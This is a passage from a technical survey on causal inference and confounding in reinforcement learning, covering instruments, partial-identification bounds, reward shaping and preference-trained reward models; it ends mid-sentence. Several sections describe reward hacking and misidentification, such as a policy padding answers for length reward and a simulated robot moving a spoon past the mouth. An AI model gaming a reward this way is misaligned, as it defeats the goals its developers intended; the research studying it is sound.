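and allow the noise to be related to the state or the action, so that it does not average to zero. In their example a firm has S active users on its website each month and chooses a level of advertising A. Its true reward is θ\*SA − A²/2, where θ\* is the unknown effectiveness of advertising. If advertising does not affect future user numbers, the best policy is A = θ\*S. The recorded reward is too high by βA² on average, perhaps because the person evaluating the campaign gains from its success.

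If the firm follows the policy A = θS and then estimates the effectiveness by regression, it gets θ\* + βθ. It adopts this estimate as its new θ, collects more data and repeats the process. With θ\* = 0.25 and β = 0.5, a firm that starts with the best policy estimates 0.375, then 0.4375, and eventually settles at 0.5. The estimate converges to θ\*/(1 − β) for β between 0 and 1. Li and colleagues call the resulting error, βθ\*/(1 − β), reinforcement bias. Here it is 0.25, twice the error of a single regression on data from the best policy. The bias is larger if advertising also attracts future users. In their calculations, it rises from 0.25 to 0.36 when each unit of advertising adds 0.6 users to the following month.

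The case of the flattering evaluator is consistent with Schulte and Poupart's argument that an agent's own experience is safe from confounding, although it seems to contradict it. More advertising really does cause a higher recorded reward, but the reward measures the wrong thing. Randomising the advertising would not fix this, and neither would an instrument that shifts advertising, because it would shift the exaggeration as well.

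Another of their examples fits the remedy better. Good consumer sentiment raises both the number of users and total sales, but the firm cannot observe it. A manager who advertises more when there are more users will see high sales in those months and give the advertising too much credit. Varying the advertising at random among months with equal numbers of users would prevent this error for a single decision, but not for a series of decisions over several months. Months with many users look valuable partly because sentiment tends to be good in them. Advertising brings in users without improving sentiment, so the manager would still overvalue it.

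Li and colleagues therefore recommend varying the number of users instead, for example through randomised trials of the website's design. They call this "causal exploration". Their version of Q-learning approximates Q(s, a) by θ·φ(s, a), where φ is a list of features, such as s, a and their product, and θ is a list of weights to learn. Let δ be the usual difference between the learning target and the current estimate. The ordinary update and the corrected one are

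θ ← θ + η δ φ(s, a)

θ ← θ + η δ φ̂

φ̂ is a prediction of the features from the instruments alone, which the algorithm learns online by regression. The ordinary update converges when δ is uncorrelated with the features, which gives the wrong answer if the noise in the reward is correlated with them. φ̂ contains only variation that comes from the instruments, so the noise averages out. Economists use the same correction in ordinary regression and call it two-stage least squares. The recorded reward stays in the target, and only the direction of the update changes. The actor-critic version, which learns a policy alongside its value estimates, makes the same change to the part that estimates values.

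The method needs at least as many instrument terms as features, which means at least six in the advertising example. The instruments must be unrelated to the noise, which nobody can check directly because the noise is unobserved. They must also affect the next state only through the current state and action. A new website design that brought more visitors this month and also made them more likely to return would break this rule. Li and colleagues prove that both algorithms remove the reinforcement bias under these and some technical conditions. For Q-learning, the proof also requires that the discount factor not be close to 1 unless the behaviour policy is nearly optimal and the instruments are strong.

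### Combining two imperfect records

A single noisy note about severity left nearly half of the bias in place. Two such notes can remove it. Suppose the clinic also keeps each patient's own account of the illness, which is right 80% of the time. Among the 500 treated patients, the expected numbers are:

| Patient's account | Patients | Nurse notes "severe" | Nurse notes "mild" | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
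| Severe | 340 | 290 | 50 | 146 |
| Mild | 160 | 80 | 80 | 104 |

We look for two scores, one for each value of the nurse's note, that add up to the number of recoveries in both rows:

290 h(severe) + 50 h(mild) = 146

80 h(severe) + 80 h(mild) = 104

The solution is h(severe) = 0.3375 and h(mild) = 0.9625. The nurse classes half of all the clinic's patients as severe, so the interventional reward for treating is 0.5 × 0.3375 + 0.5 × 0.9625 = 0.65. For the untreated patients, the same steps give h(severe) = 0.1375 and h(mild) = 0.7625, which average to 0.45.

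Statisticians call h a bridge function. The nurse's errors make severe and mild cases look more alike than they are, and h widens the difference by just enough to compensate. The patients' accounts provide the second equation needed to calculate the size of this correction.

The calculation assumes that, among patients of equal severity, the two records err independently of each other and of treatment and recovery. If the nurse listened to the patient before writing the note, the assumption fails, and this cannot be detected from the records because they do not contain the true severity. The notes must also have enough possible values. If illness came in three grades that differed in both treatment and recovery, notes with only two values would not generally be enough.

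### Moving an estimate to another population

An estimate that is right for one clinic can be wrong for another. If 80% of a second clinic's patients were severe, treating everyone there would give a recovery rate of 0.50 and treating nobody would give 0.30, even though the drug worked the same way. If both clinics recorded severity, the second could estimate its overall recovery rates from the first clinic's recovery rates at each level of severity and its own proportion of patients at each level.

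Liao, Ren and Yang (2026), in *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding*, extend this idea to data with hidden confounders. They have two sets of records and want a policy for a third population, the target. Besides the context X, the action A and the reward Y, the records contain a variable W that affects the reward but that the action does not affect. The first source has the same reward mechanism as the target but a different distribution of W. The second has the same distribution of W but a different reward mechanism. Two equations combine them:

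E₁[h(W, A, X) − Y | Z] = 0

g(a, x) = E₂[h(W, a, x) | X = x]

E₁ and E₂ are averages over the first and second source. The first equation uses Z as instruments for both A and W to find how the reward depends on W, A and X without confounding. The second averages the result over the right distribution of W, which gives the target's interventional reward g. If the action affects W, confounding can distort this averaging too, so Liao and colleagues add a bridge equation with proxies, similar to the one for the two notes.

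They tested the method on simulated one-step decisions with a known answer, using between 250 and 16,000 records per source. With more records, the error in its estimated rewards fell from about 1.7 to 0.085. Every simplified version stopped improving at a much higher error: about 0.24 when using only the first source, 0.30 when leaving out the instruments, and 0.31 when pooling the sources without correction. Using only the second source was worst, at 0.37. Correcting for confounding in a population with the wrong reward mechanism was less accurate than making no correction.

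In a five-step problem with four states and four actions, the learned policy's value was 0.119 below the best possible with 1,000 trajectories per source and 0.005 below with 32,000. Pooling the data without correction left it about 0.44 below. These simulations were built to satisfy the method's assumptions. In practice, a designer would have to know which mechanisms each source shares with the target, and could not check this against the target's outcomes before using the policy there.

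### Inferring the hidden factor from repeated records

Another option is to estimate the hidden factor itself. If every patient had an unrestricted hidden factor at every moment, there would be as many unknown factors as records. Yu and colleagues assume that each confounder either stays constant for a given patient, like educational background, or affects all patients at a given moment, like a holiday. With 1,000 patients and 50 time steps, this leaves 1,050 sets of hidden factors to estimate instead of 50,000.

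The two-way deconfounder represents unmeasured confounders with a short list of numbers for each patient and each time step. It trains neural networks to predict the recorded actions, rewards and next observations from these numbers, while adjusting the numbers themselves. Predicting the actions helps estimate the confounders because the confounders influence the actions too. To evaluate a new policy, the method simulates each patient under that policy while holding the estimated confounders fixed. It estimates how good a policy is but does not search for a better one.

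In a simulation of tumour growth that satisfied the assumption, the method had smaller errors than all the alternatives tested, and its errors were centred on zero. Yu and colleagues then added confounders specific to both a patient and a moment. In a simpler simulation, the method kept its advantage until the assumption failed completely, but in the tumour simulation it outperformed the others only when the assumption held exactly.

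They also used records of 3,707 intensive-care patients, for whom nobody knows the true value of an untried policy. The deconfounder's prediction error on held-out data was 0.251, against 0.252 for a model that ignored hidden confounders, a difference smaller than the standard errors of 0.005 to 0.006. Even a larger difference would not have shown that the method had removed confounding, because a confounded model can still make accurate predictions for patients treated by the same doctors.

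The method would be a poor choice for the clinic with monthly visits because each patient's severity changes independently every month, which the assumption rules out. If severity were a lasting trait, the method could estimate it from how often the doctors treated a patient and how often the patient recovered.

### Adjusting for a reconstructed past

Vo and colleagues attempt a back-door adjustment without ever observing the confounder. Their algorithm, DoSAC, extends soft actor-critic, a common method for controlling simulated robots that encourages the policy to stay somewhat random. In their causal graph, a hidden factor u influences successive actions. The previous action also affects the current state, so the current state and action are linked through the path state ← previous action ← u → action. They want the policy that would remain without this link. Writing s₋ and a₋ for the previous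 state and action, the back-door formula is

π(a | do(s)) = Σ p(a | s, s₋, a₋) p(s₋, a₋)

The weights p(s₋, a₋) have to describe the whole data set, whatever the current state, just as the weights for severity describe all the clinic's patients. DoSAC instead uses a neural network, the "backdoor reconstructor", to guess the previous state and action from the current state. It then draws an action based on the current state and the guess. This changes the weights to p(s₋, a₋ | s), and the sum becomes

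Σ p(a | s, s₋, a₋) p(s₋, a₋ | s) = π(a | s)

which is the ordinary policy without any adjustment. The same substitution in the clinic would weight severity by its share among treated patients, giving 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.50, the original wrong answer. Drawing previous states and actions at random from the agent's stored experience would give the right weights. A guess based on the current state cannot tell the agent anything about the hidden factor that the state does not.

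Even with the right weights, the formula estimates the effect of the state on the action, not the effect of the action on the reward, and DoSAC's learning target uses the recorded reward without correcting it. If u also influenced the reward directly, adjusting for the previous state and action would not block that path. The method has to assume that u has no direct effect on the reward, and this cannot be confirmed from the agent's data while u is hidden.

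DoSAC's reported scores are nevertheless much higher than those of soft actor-critic. Vo and colleagues trained both methods on simulated control tasks with a random disturbance added to every action, then tested them without it. On Humanoid, a simulated human figure, DoSAC averaged 2,361 and soft actor-critic 1,079. On Walker2d, a two-legged walker, the averages were 3,984 and 652. When the disturbance was kept during testing, the Humanoid scores were 525 for DoSAC and 421 for soft actor-critic.

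A causal correction is unlikely to explain these gains. The disturbance comes from a fixed distribution and does not depend on the agent's choices, so it is random noise, possibly with a constant bias, rather than a confounder. DoSAC also did better without any disturbance in training or testing, scoring 3,630 against 2,285 on Humanoid. Yet Vo and colleagues prove that its objective reduces to soft actor-critic's when there are no confounders. A likelier explanation is the design of the policy network, which can represent a wider range of behaviour because it generates a random guess before choosing an action.

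### Putting the estimate into the learning target

Once the data identify the interventional reward, the designer can use it in place of the recorded one. Write r̂(s, a) for the estimate of E[r | s, do(a)], and P̂ for the estimated chance of each next state if the agent takes the action. The target for Q-learning becomes

target = r̂(s, a) + γ Σ P̂(s' | s, do(a)) max Q(s', a')

where the sum runs over next states. For the monthly clinic, this target leads to the correct values, 6.5 for always treating and 4.5 for never treating. Correcting r̂ alone is enough there because severity does not carry over to the next month. In Rawat's example of the engine with a hidden grade, the whole error came from the next state, so a corrected reward with uncorrected transitions would have changed nothing.

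The new target is less noisy than a recorded reward because r̂ averages over chance variation in outcomes, but its errors persist because every update for the same state and action repeats them. If the clinic adjusted only for the nurse's note, r̂ would be about 0.58 for treating and 0.52 for not treating. The agent would value the two policies at 5.8 and 5.2, and further training on the same estimates would not bring these values closer to 6.5 and 4.5. If none of the routes to identification is available, the records determine only a range of possible values for r̂.

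## When hidden causes leave only a range: bounds, cautious targets and reward shaping

Suppose the clinic has no severity column, no instrument and no pair of notes to combine. Its records still rule out some values of the interventional rewards, because they show how half of the patients fared under each action. Partial identification means finding the range of values consistent with the data.

### The range the records allow

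The doctors treated 500 of the clinic's 1,000 patients, and 250 of those recovered. If the clinic had treated everyone, these 250 would still have recovered. Nobody knows how many of the other 500 would have recovered with treatment, but the number must be between 0 and 500, so the interventional reward for treating lies between 0.25 and 0.75. Among the untreated, 300 recovered, so by the same reasoning the reward for not treating lies between 0.30 and 0.80.

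The economist Charles Manski developed bounds of this kind. For rewards between r_min and r_max, they are

P(a) E[Y | a] + (1 − P(a)) r_min ≤ E[Y | do(a)] ≤ P(a) E[Y | a] + (1 − P(a)) r_max

Both of the clinic's ranges contain the truth, 0.65 for treating and 0.45 for not treating. But they overlap so much that treatment could do anything from lowering the recovery rate by 0.55 to raising it by 0.45. Data from more patients would make the end points more precise but would not narrow the ranges. With two actions and rewards between 0 and 1, the range for the difference always has a width of exactly 1 and includes zero. *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues, 2020) describes Manski's bounds as too conservative to identify the better of two actions. The clinic can use the bounds to refute a claim that treating everyone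 would cure 80% of patients, but not to choose between treating and not treating.

### Carrying the bounds from step to step

Since a hidden factor can distort the next state as well as the reward, Zhang and Bareinboim (2024), in *Eligibility Traces for Confounding Robust Off-Policy Evaluation*, bound both and combine the results in what they call the causal Bellman equation. Their version evaluates a fixed policy. Li, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*, adapt it to the best policy, for which the lower bound is

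Q_low(s, a) = P(a | s) [r̃(s, a) + γ Σ P̃(s' | s, a) V_low(s')] + (1 − P(a | s)) [r_min + γ min V_low(s')]

where V_low(s) is the highest Q_low(s, a) in state s, and the minimum runs over all states. The first bracket comes from the records. It contains the average observed reward r̃ and the observed frequencies P̃ of the next states, and its weight is the share of the time that the behaviour policy took action a. The rest of the time it did something else, so the records cannot show what a would have led to. The second bracket fills this gap with the lowest possible reward, followed by a move to the worst state. The upper bound uses the highest reward and the best state instead.

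The learner sees only one state in the clinic with monthly visits, so the calculation is short. Starting from zero, the lower bound on the best policy's value is 0.30 after one round of updates, 0.30 + 0.9 × 0.30 = 0.57 after two and 0.81 after three, and it settles at 3.0. The upper bound settles at 8.0. The best policy is always to treat, and its true value is 6.5. The gap between the best and worst cases grows from 0.5 for one month to 5 over the long run. Zhang and Bareinboim prove that narrowing their bounds requires further assumptions.

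A cautious policy maximises the lower bound on reward. It will earn at least that much on average, whatever the confounder is, and da Costa Cunha and colleagues describe systems that act only when the lower bound exceeds a threshold. In the clinic, the cautious policy is to treat nobody, because the lower bound is 0.30 without treatment and 0.25 with it. This policy earns 4.5, which is more than the guaranteed 3.0 but less than the 5.5 that the doctors achieve, so the guarantee keeps the clinic from expecting too much of a policy but not from picking the wrong one. Because the doctors treat exactly half of their patients, both bounds rank the two actions in the same order as the misleading averages.

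An agent that can still explore should use the upper bound. It has reason to try any action whose best case is good, and it can skip any action whose best case is worse than what it already achieves. Bandit algorithms can do this by capping their estimates at the upper bounds.

### A cautious deep Q-network

A deep Q-network, or DQN, is Q-learning with a neural network in place of the table. After each recorded step, an ordinary DQN updates its estimate for only the recorded action, while Li, Zhang and Bareinboim's Causal-DQN updates its estimates for all actions. The recorded action gets the usual Q-learning target. Every other action gets r_min plus γ times the value of the worst next state, which the algorithm finds by sampling states and taking the lowest estimate. Averaged over many visits to the same state, these targets give the lower bound.

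The researchers tested it on twelve Atari games. The data came from a demonstrator, a strong game-playing program that saw the whole screen, while the learners saw the screen with parts masked. In Pong, for example, the mask covered the opponent. The demonstrator tends to hit the ball towards the centre only when the opponent is stuck in a corner, so a learner that cannot see the opponent will overrate centre shots.

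All learners trained for one million steps and then played with the mask on. The baselines were a DQN that learned from the demonstrator's play, a version of it with memory, and a DQN that learned from its own play on the masked screen. Scores are averages over five runs:

| Game | Hidden from the learner | Demonstrator | DQN, own play | DQN, demonstrator's play | Causal-DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
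| Pong | opponent, score | 20.8 | −20.8 | −20.8 | 21.0 |
| Breakout | score, lives | 219.2 | 2.2 | 1.2 | 131.2 |
| Boxing | right half and edges of the ring, score, time | 89.0 | −0.6 | −9.8 | 71.5 |
| Gopher | gopher's tunnel, score | 5,481 | 289 | 752 | 7,327 |
| Mean of all 12 games (random play = 0, demonstrator = 1) | | 1.00 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 1.04 |

The version with memory averaged 0.09. Causal-DQN outscored every baseline in all twelve games, and it beat the demonstrator in seven.

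It is doubtful that confounding explains much of this gap. In Breakout, the mask hid only the score and the remaining lives, which have little influence on where the ball goes next. Yet the DQN that learned from the demonstrator scored below the random-play average of 1.7. The DQN that learned from its own play also failed, even though its data had no confounding. It failed because its training was too short, as the researchers report that such agents usually start to improve only after three million steps.

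Poor coverage is a more likely cause. A good demonstrator seldom makes bad moves, so its records contain little evidence to correct a network that overestimates their value. Causal-DQN lowers the estimate for every action in proportion to how rarely the demonstrator took it, which fixes this problem whether or not there is hidden confounding. It also makes the agent partly imitate the demonstrator. Da Costa Cunha and colleagues treat gaps in the data and confounding as separate problems, with conservative learning addressing the first and causal adjustment the second. None of the baselines was a conservative method or an imitator, so the scores cannot show which problem Causal-DQN solved.

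Tests with a second, stronger demonstrator showed that the method depends on what the records contain. Causal-DQN reached only 55% of that demonstrator's level on average. In Boxing it scored −16.9, because this demonstrator fought in the right half of the ring, where the learner could see nothing. With the left half masked instead, Causal-DQN scored the maximum of 100.

### Shaping the reward without changing the goal

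Bounds can also serve as hints. Reward shaping adds extra rewards to guide an agent that would otherwise wait a long time for informative ones. Careless additions can change what the agent learns to do, and *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (2025) warns that they may lead to reward hacking, in which the agent collects the extra reward and neglects the task. In 1999 Ng, Harada and Russell proved that one form of addition is safe. Choose any bounded function Φ(s), called the potential, as a rough score of how promising each state is. The shaped reward is then

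r' = r + γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

Over an episode that starts in s₀, the additions are

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

Each potential appears twice with opposite signs, apart from the first, so the sum is −Φ(s₀). The agent's actions cannot affect its starting state, so every policy's return from that state changes by the same amount, and the best policy remains the best. If episodes end, the potential of the final state must be zero, as *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) points out. Otherwise a leftover term would make some endings more rewarding than others. The result holds even if Φ changes during training.

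The earlier three-cell corridor, where γ is 0.9 and the true values are 0.81, 0.9 and 1, shows how a wrong potential can slow learning. If Φ equals the true values, every step forward earns a shaped reward of 0 and standing still in the first cell earns 0.9 × 0.81 − 0.81 = −0.081, so the agent can tell at once that moving forward is better. If the potentials are in the wrong order, 1, 0.9 and 0.81, the first step forward earns −0.19 and standing still earns −0.1, so standing still looks better at first. Walking to the end is still the best policy, because it returns −0.19 over the long run while standing still for ever returns −1, but the agent needs longer to find it.

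Using a doubtful causal estimate for shaping is thus fairly harmless, whereas averaging it with the observed reward can change the best policy. But if the observed rewards are confounded, shaping preserves the policy that is best under those confounded rewards. Shaping therefore suits an agent that collects its own, unconfounded rewards and can use someone else's records to learn faster.

### Potentials from confounded records

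Ng, Harada and Russell suggested the best achievable value of each state as a good potential. An agent does not know these values before learning, and estimates from confounded records can be badly wrong. Li, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data*, instead use the upper bound from the causal Bellman equation. Given records from several demonstrators, they take the lowest upper bound for each state, since all of the bounds are valid.

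Their first example is a robot that walks down a hallway in small or big steps. It can be stable or unstable, and a hidden factor determines which step size will steady it. One demonstrator knows this factor and always steadies itself, while the other always does the opposite. At the start of the hallway, the estimates are:

| Source of the estimate | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|
| True best value | 5.0 | 5.5 |
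| Standard method, competent demonstrator | 10 | 10 |
| Standard method, incompetent demonstrator | −23 | −42 |
| Causal upper bound, both demonstrators | 9.0 | 9.5 |

Potentials from the competent demonstrator would not reward the robot for becoming stable, and those from the incompetent one would penalise it for doing so. The causal bounds are both 4 points too high, but the difference between them, 0.5, is exactly right. This is partly luck, because shaping depends on differences between potentials and the theorem guarantees only that each bound is high enough. Bounds of 9.5 for unstable and 9.0 for stable would have been just as valid, but would have penalised the robot for becoming stable.

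An upper bound helps the agent explore. Shaping lowers the true value of every action in a state by Φ(s). If Φ(s) is at least the best achievable value, no action has a true shaped value above zero. An agent that starts all its estimates at zero therefore overrates untried actions and keeps trying them until experience lowers the estimates. For the stable robot, the best shaped value is 5.5 − 9.5 = −4. With the potential of −42, it would be 47.5, so the estimate for the best action would start 47.5 points too low. Li, Zhang and Bareinboim prove a limit on their agent's total regret that grows with the sixth power of the episode length for most state-action pairs, but only with the fifth power for pairs that can be identified as clearly poor from the potential.

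The experiments used four small grid worlds where wind pushes the agent off course. The demonstrators can sense the wind, but the agent cannot. In an empty grid, causal potentials did no better than potentials computed naively from the records. In two grids with lava, a demonstrator took a dangerous northern route but moved only when the air was still. Naive potentials led the agent along this route and into the lava, while causal potentials led it to the safe route. In a fourth grid with three coins, the agent learned to collect the one coin that was worth the risk. The algorithm without shaping did badly in every grid, but this is weak evidence about the effect of shaping, because that algorithm assumes rewards between 0 and 1 and these grids have negative rewards.

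### Shaping for simulated robots

The equation does not carry over directly to a simulated robot with continuous actions and states, because the probability of any exact action is zero and no program can search every state for the best one. *Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping* (Juliani, Li and Bareinboim, 2026) replaces the probability with a bell-curve density, the best action with an average over recorded actions, and the best state overall with the best nearby state. An average can be lower than a maximum, so the resulting potential may no longer be an upper bound.

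They created confounding by removing sensor readings, such as a joint angle or a speed, from both the records and the learner's view. This gave 18 settings across six tasks. The scores below are relative to soft actor-critic without shaping, on the same reduced readings:

| Method | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Causal shaping | 1.29 | 1.09 |
| Shaping with conservative Q-learning values | 0.85 | 0.85 |
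| Shaping with a reward inferred from demonstrations | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Soft actor-critic with memory, no shaping | 1.93 | 0.89 |

Causal shaping helped most with Hopper, a one-legged robot. When the thigh-angle reading was missing, shaping raised the average score from 1,450 to 2,762, compared with 3,500 for an agent with all its sensors. More than half of the gain in the mean comes from another Hopper setting, with four angular readings missing, where shaping raised the average from 372 to 1,442. The standard deviation there was 1,449, and the agent with memory scored 3,468. For agents with memory, missing sensors are partly a problem of inferring the present state from the past, which memory solved in the simpler tasks but not in the more complex ones.

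The experiment also departs from the theorem, because its listed settings use a discount factor of 1 in the shaping term but 0.99 in the learner. The added rewards therefore do not fully cancel, which leaves a small bonus at every step equal to 1% of the next state's scaled potential. This bonus can change the best policy and may have caused some of the gains and losses.

### What a bad bound still costs

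With the correct discount factor, a bad potential cannot change which policy is best, but it can still leave the agent with a worse one when training time is limited. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) stresses that the standard theorems show only that shaping is safe, not that it helps. In one test on Ant, a four-legged robot, with one reading of rotational speed removed, causal shaping lowered the average score from 3,750 to 2,963. Juliani and colleagues also had to multiply the potential by a factor between 0.001 and 1, chosen separately for each task, and they report that performance is sensitive to this choice.

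Even adding the same constant c to every potential affects learning. The differences between states' potentials stay the same, but the reward for every ordinary step falls by (1 − γ)c, so actions the agent has tried look worse than those it has not. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that the benefit of shaping depends on the initial Q-values for this reason, and that a well-chosen constant can increase it.

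A valid bound can also be useless. If the demonstrators rarely took the actions that matter, the upper bound is close to the maximum in every state, so a potential built from it is nearly constant and gives the agent little guidance. The monthly clinic is an extreme case because both actions lead to the same state, so even a perfectly accurate potential could not help the agent choose between them.

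### Limiting how strong the confounder may be

Manski's bounds allow for a confounder of any strength, and a standard analysis assumes that there is none. Sensitivity models lie in between. The most common is the marginal sensitivity model, which limits how much the hidden factor u can change the odds of an action:

1/Λ ≤ (odds of a given s and u) / (odds of a given s) ≤ Λ

In the clinic, the overall chance of treatment is 50%, or odds of 1. Severe patients have an 80% chance, or odds of 4, and mild ones have odds of 1/4, so the true Λ is 4. An analyst who cannot see severity has to assume a value, and the records then give these ranges:

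| Assumed Λ | Treating | Not treating |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no confounding) | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 1.25 | 0.45 to 0.55 | 0.55 to 0.64 |
| 2 | 0.38 to 0.63 | 0.45 to 0.70 |
| 4 | 0.31 to 0.69 | 0.38 to 0.75 |
| No limit | 0.25 to 0.75 | 0.30 to 0.80 |
| *Truth* | *0.65* | *0.45* |

At Λ = 1.25 the two ranges touch, so a hidden factor that raised some patients' chance of treatment from 50% to 56% would be enough to undermine the conclusion that treatment does harm. This warning is useful and much more specific than Manski's bounds provide. But no value of Λ leads to the right conclusion, that treatment helps. At Λ = 2 the range for treating stops at 0.625 and does not include the true value.

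The result therefore depends mainly on the choice of Λ. According to *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025), policymakers choose it based on their prior beliefs about the confounding. *Robust Fitted-Q-Evaluation and Iteration under Sequentially Exogenous Unobserved Confounders* (Bruns-Smith and Zhou, 2023) suggests comparing the hidden factor with recorded ones. If no recorded measurement changes the odds of treatment by more than a factor of 2, an expert might argue that nothing unrecorded does either. The paper adds that observational data cannot test any such limit. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) advises trusting an estimate when its range is narrow and collecting better data when it is wide. That advice is sound only if there are good grounds for the choice of Λ, since assuming Λ = 1 always makes the range as narrow as possible.

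A single Λ also has to cover every patient, so if doctors treat a few almost automatically because of something unrecorded, Λ must be very large and the ranges become nearly as wide as Manski's. *Robust Sensitivity Analysis via Augmented Percentile Bootstrap* (2025) proposes a model that lets the strength of confounding vary and allows for some patients who were certain to be treated or certain not to be.

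Bruns-Smith and Zhou bring the model into Q-learning. Let T = r + γV_low(s') be the usual target with a lower bound for the next state's value. The cautious estimate for an action is

Q_low(s, a) = α × (average of T) + (1 − α) × (average of the worst 1/(1 + Λ) of T)

with α = P(a | s) + (1 − P(a | s))/Λ. For treatment in a single month with Λ = 4, α is 0.625. The worst fifth of treated patients all failed to recover, so the estimate is 0.625 × 0.50 + 0.375 × 0 = 0.31, as in the table. The causal Bellman equation fills the gap with the worst reward and state imaginable, whereas this formula uses the worst outcomes that actually followed the action. For the monthly clinic, it raises the guaranteed value from 3.0 to 3.75.

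The method assumes that the hidden factor is new at every step, so it can apply the limit one step at a time. Namkoong and colleagues study hidden factors that can persist, and find that even slight confounding of every decision can cause bias that grows exponentially with the number of decisions. If each decision can distort the weight of a recorded episode by a factor of 1.2, ten decisions can distort it by a factor of about 6. They therefore derive bounds for cases where confounding affects only one decision. Their example is sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. An undiagnosed heart condition may influence whether a patient gets antibiotics on arrival, but after that the staff mostly follow standard protocols based on recorded measurements. In simulations of this kind, their bounds stayed narrow enough to compare policies under meaningful amounts of confounding, while a simpler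 bound became too wide at almost any amount.

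## Reward models trained on human preferences

When no program can check an answer, developers of language models often ask people to compare pairs of answers and fit a reward model to their choices. The reward model is itself a language model, which outputs a number r(x, y) for an answer y to a prompt x. Reinforcement learning from human feedback then trains the policy to give answers that score highly. The standard Bradley–Terry model turns rewards into choices:

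P(y beats y') = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y')), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

An answer has a 50% chance of being preferred when the two rewards are equal, and an 88% chance when its reward is higher by 2. Training minimises −log σ(r_w − r_l), summed over all pairs, where r_w is the reward of the preferred answer and r_l that of the rejected one.

### How length comes to earn reward

Suppose that raters care only about correctness and that every pair contains one right and one wrong answer. Suppose also that right answers are long 80% of the time and wrong ones 40% of the time. Of 100 pairs, 48 have a long right answer and a short wrong one, and 8 have the reverse. Raters therefore prefer the longer answer in 48 of the 56 pairs where the lengths differ. A reward model that cannot detect correctness fits these choices best by giving long answers ln 6 ≈ 1.8 more reward than short ones. A policy can then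 gain 1.8 in reward by padding a short answer, without getting any more questions right.

A reward model that judged correctness perfectly would have no use for length. Real ones judge it imperfectly, and length is easy to measure.

Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, made the first systematic study of such errors. They generated 52,326 comparisons for each of three simulated robot tasks from a known true reward, fitted a reward model to them, and trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true one:

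| Task | Learned reward's accuracy on new comparisons | Success rate, trained on learned reward | Success rate, trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In the feeding task, nearly all the recorded attempts bring the spoon to the mouth from the front. A reward for the signed distance between spoon and mouth therefore predicts the comparisons about as well as a reward for being close. But the signed distance keeps improving after the spoon passes the mouth, so the trained robot moves the spoon towards the head and even behind it. Under the learned reward, this policy scored 277 and the policy trained on the true reward scored 124, which rules out a failure of the reinforcement learning. The reward model's inputs also contained all the information it needed. However,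 the comparisons lacked attempts behind the head, where optimisation led the policy.

### Three reasons for a correlation

In the padding example, length predicts preference only because of how the data were gathered. Raters would be indifferent between two equally correct answers of different lengths, so the remedy is to collect or construct pairs in which the longer answer is not the more correct one. To measure the effect of leaving such correlations in the data, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, simulated preferences based on truthfulness and instruction-following and varied how strongly the two were correlated in the training data. As the correlation rose from 0 to 0.9, accuracy on pairs similar to the training data fell only from 69.3% to 67.6%. On pairs with the correlation reversed, it fell from 64.5% to 57.8%. The actual correlation in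 the data set they used is 0.63.

A true confounder is a property of the rater that affects both which answers they see and which they prefer. In Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's example, medical experts ask about niche topics, receive answers full of jargon and like them that way. A reward model trained on everyone's pooled choices may learn to reward jargon for all users. Editing the jargon out of the experts' answers would not reveal the mistake, because the experts do prefer jargon. The remedy is to show the same prompts to different kinds of rater, or to record what each rater wants and adjust for it.

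Adjustment fails if the rater's aim completely determines the type of prompt. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested this with raters who judged either helpfulness or harmlessness. When each group saw only its own type of prompt, all three reward models scored just under 55% on the other type, including one designed to ignore prompt type. The models did better when the training data included some mismatched pairs of rater and prompt. They also received each rater's aim, which real preference datasets seldom include.

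Raters may also respond to the feature itself. *JudgmentBench* (2026) regenerated the worse answer in 300 pairs to reverse which answer was longer. It estimates that length accounts for about 66% of the raters' original above-chance preference for the better answer, but cautions that length and quality may be inherently linked. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), length carried the most weight in people's choices, although the survey of their priorities never named it. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) notes that pairwise comparisons also tend to favour assertive answers.

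If length really does cause people to prefer an answer, a correct causal estimate will keep its effect. If that is a fault, it is because the reward measures the wrong thing, as with the patients who were pleased to get needless antibiotics. Someone then has to decide whether the preference should count, and that is not obvious for length. In their own words, 32% of participants in the same survey praised detail and 12% praised brevity. Fokoué (2026), in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence*, proposes randomly assigned answer templates as an instrument, but raters can see a template's format and may respond to it.

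The size of the problem also varies between data sets. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) reports an average length of 956 characters for preferred answers and 940 for rejected ones, a gap too small to explain many choices.

### Crome: training on edited answers

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) adds artificial pairs to the training data. In its causal graph, an answer has causal attributes, such as factuality and relevance, and spurious ones, such as length and formatting. The true reward depends only on the question and the causal attributes. The spurious attributes may be correlated with both, and the method doesn't require a list of them.

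Their method, Crome, works as follows:

1. A language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, names the causal attributes that matter for the task.
2. It rewrites answers to improve or worsen one attribute at a time. An improved version should beat the original, and the original should beat a worsened version.
3. The method attaches pairs of answers to an unrelated question and labels them as ties. Neither answer is relevant any more, so the remaining differences should earn nothing.
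4. It keeps the artificial pairs on which an ordinary reward model is wrong or unsure.

With Δ for the difference in reward between the two answers in a pair, the training loss is

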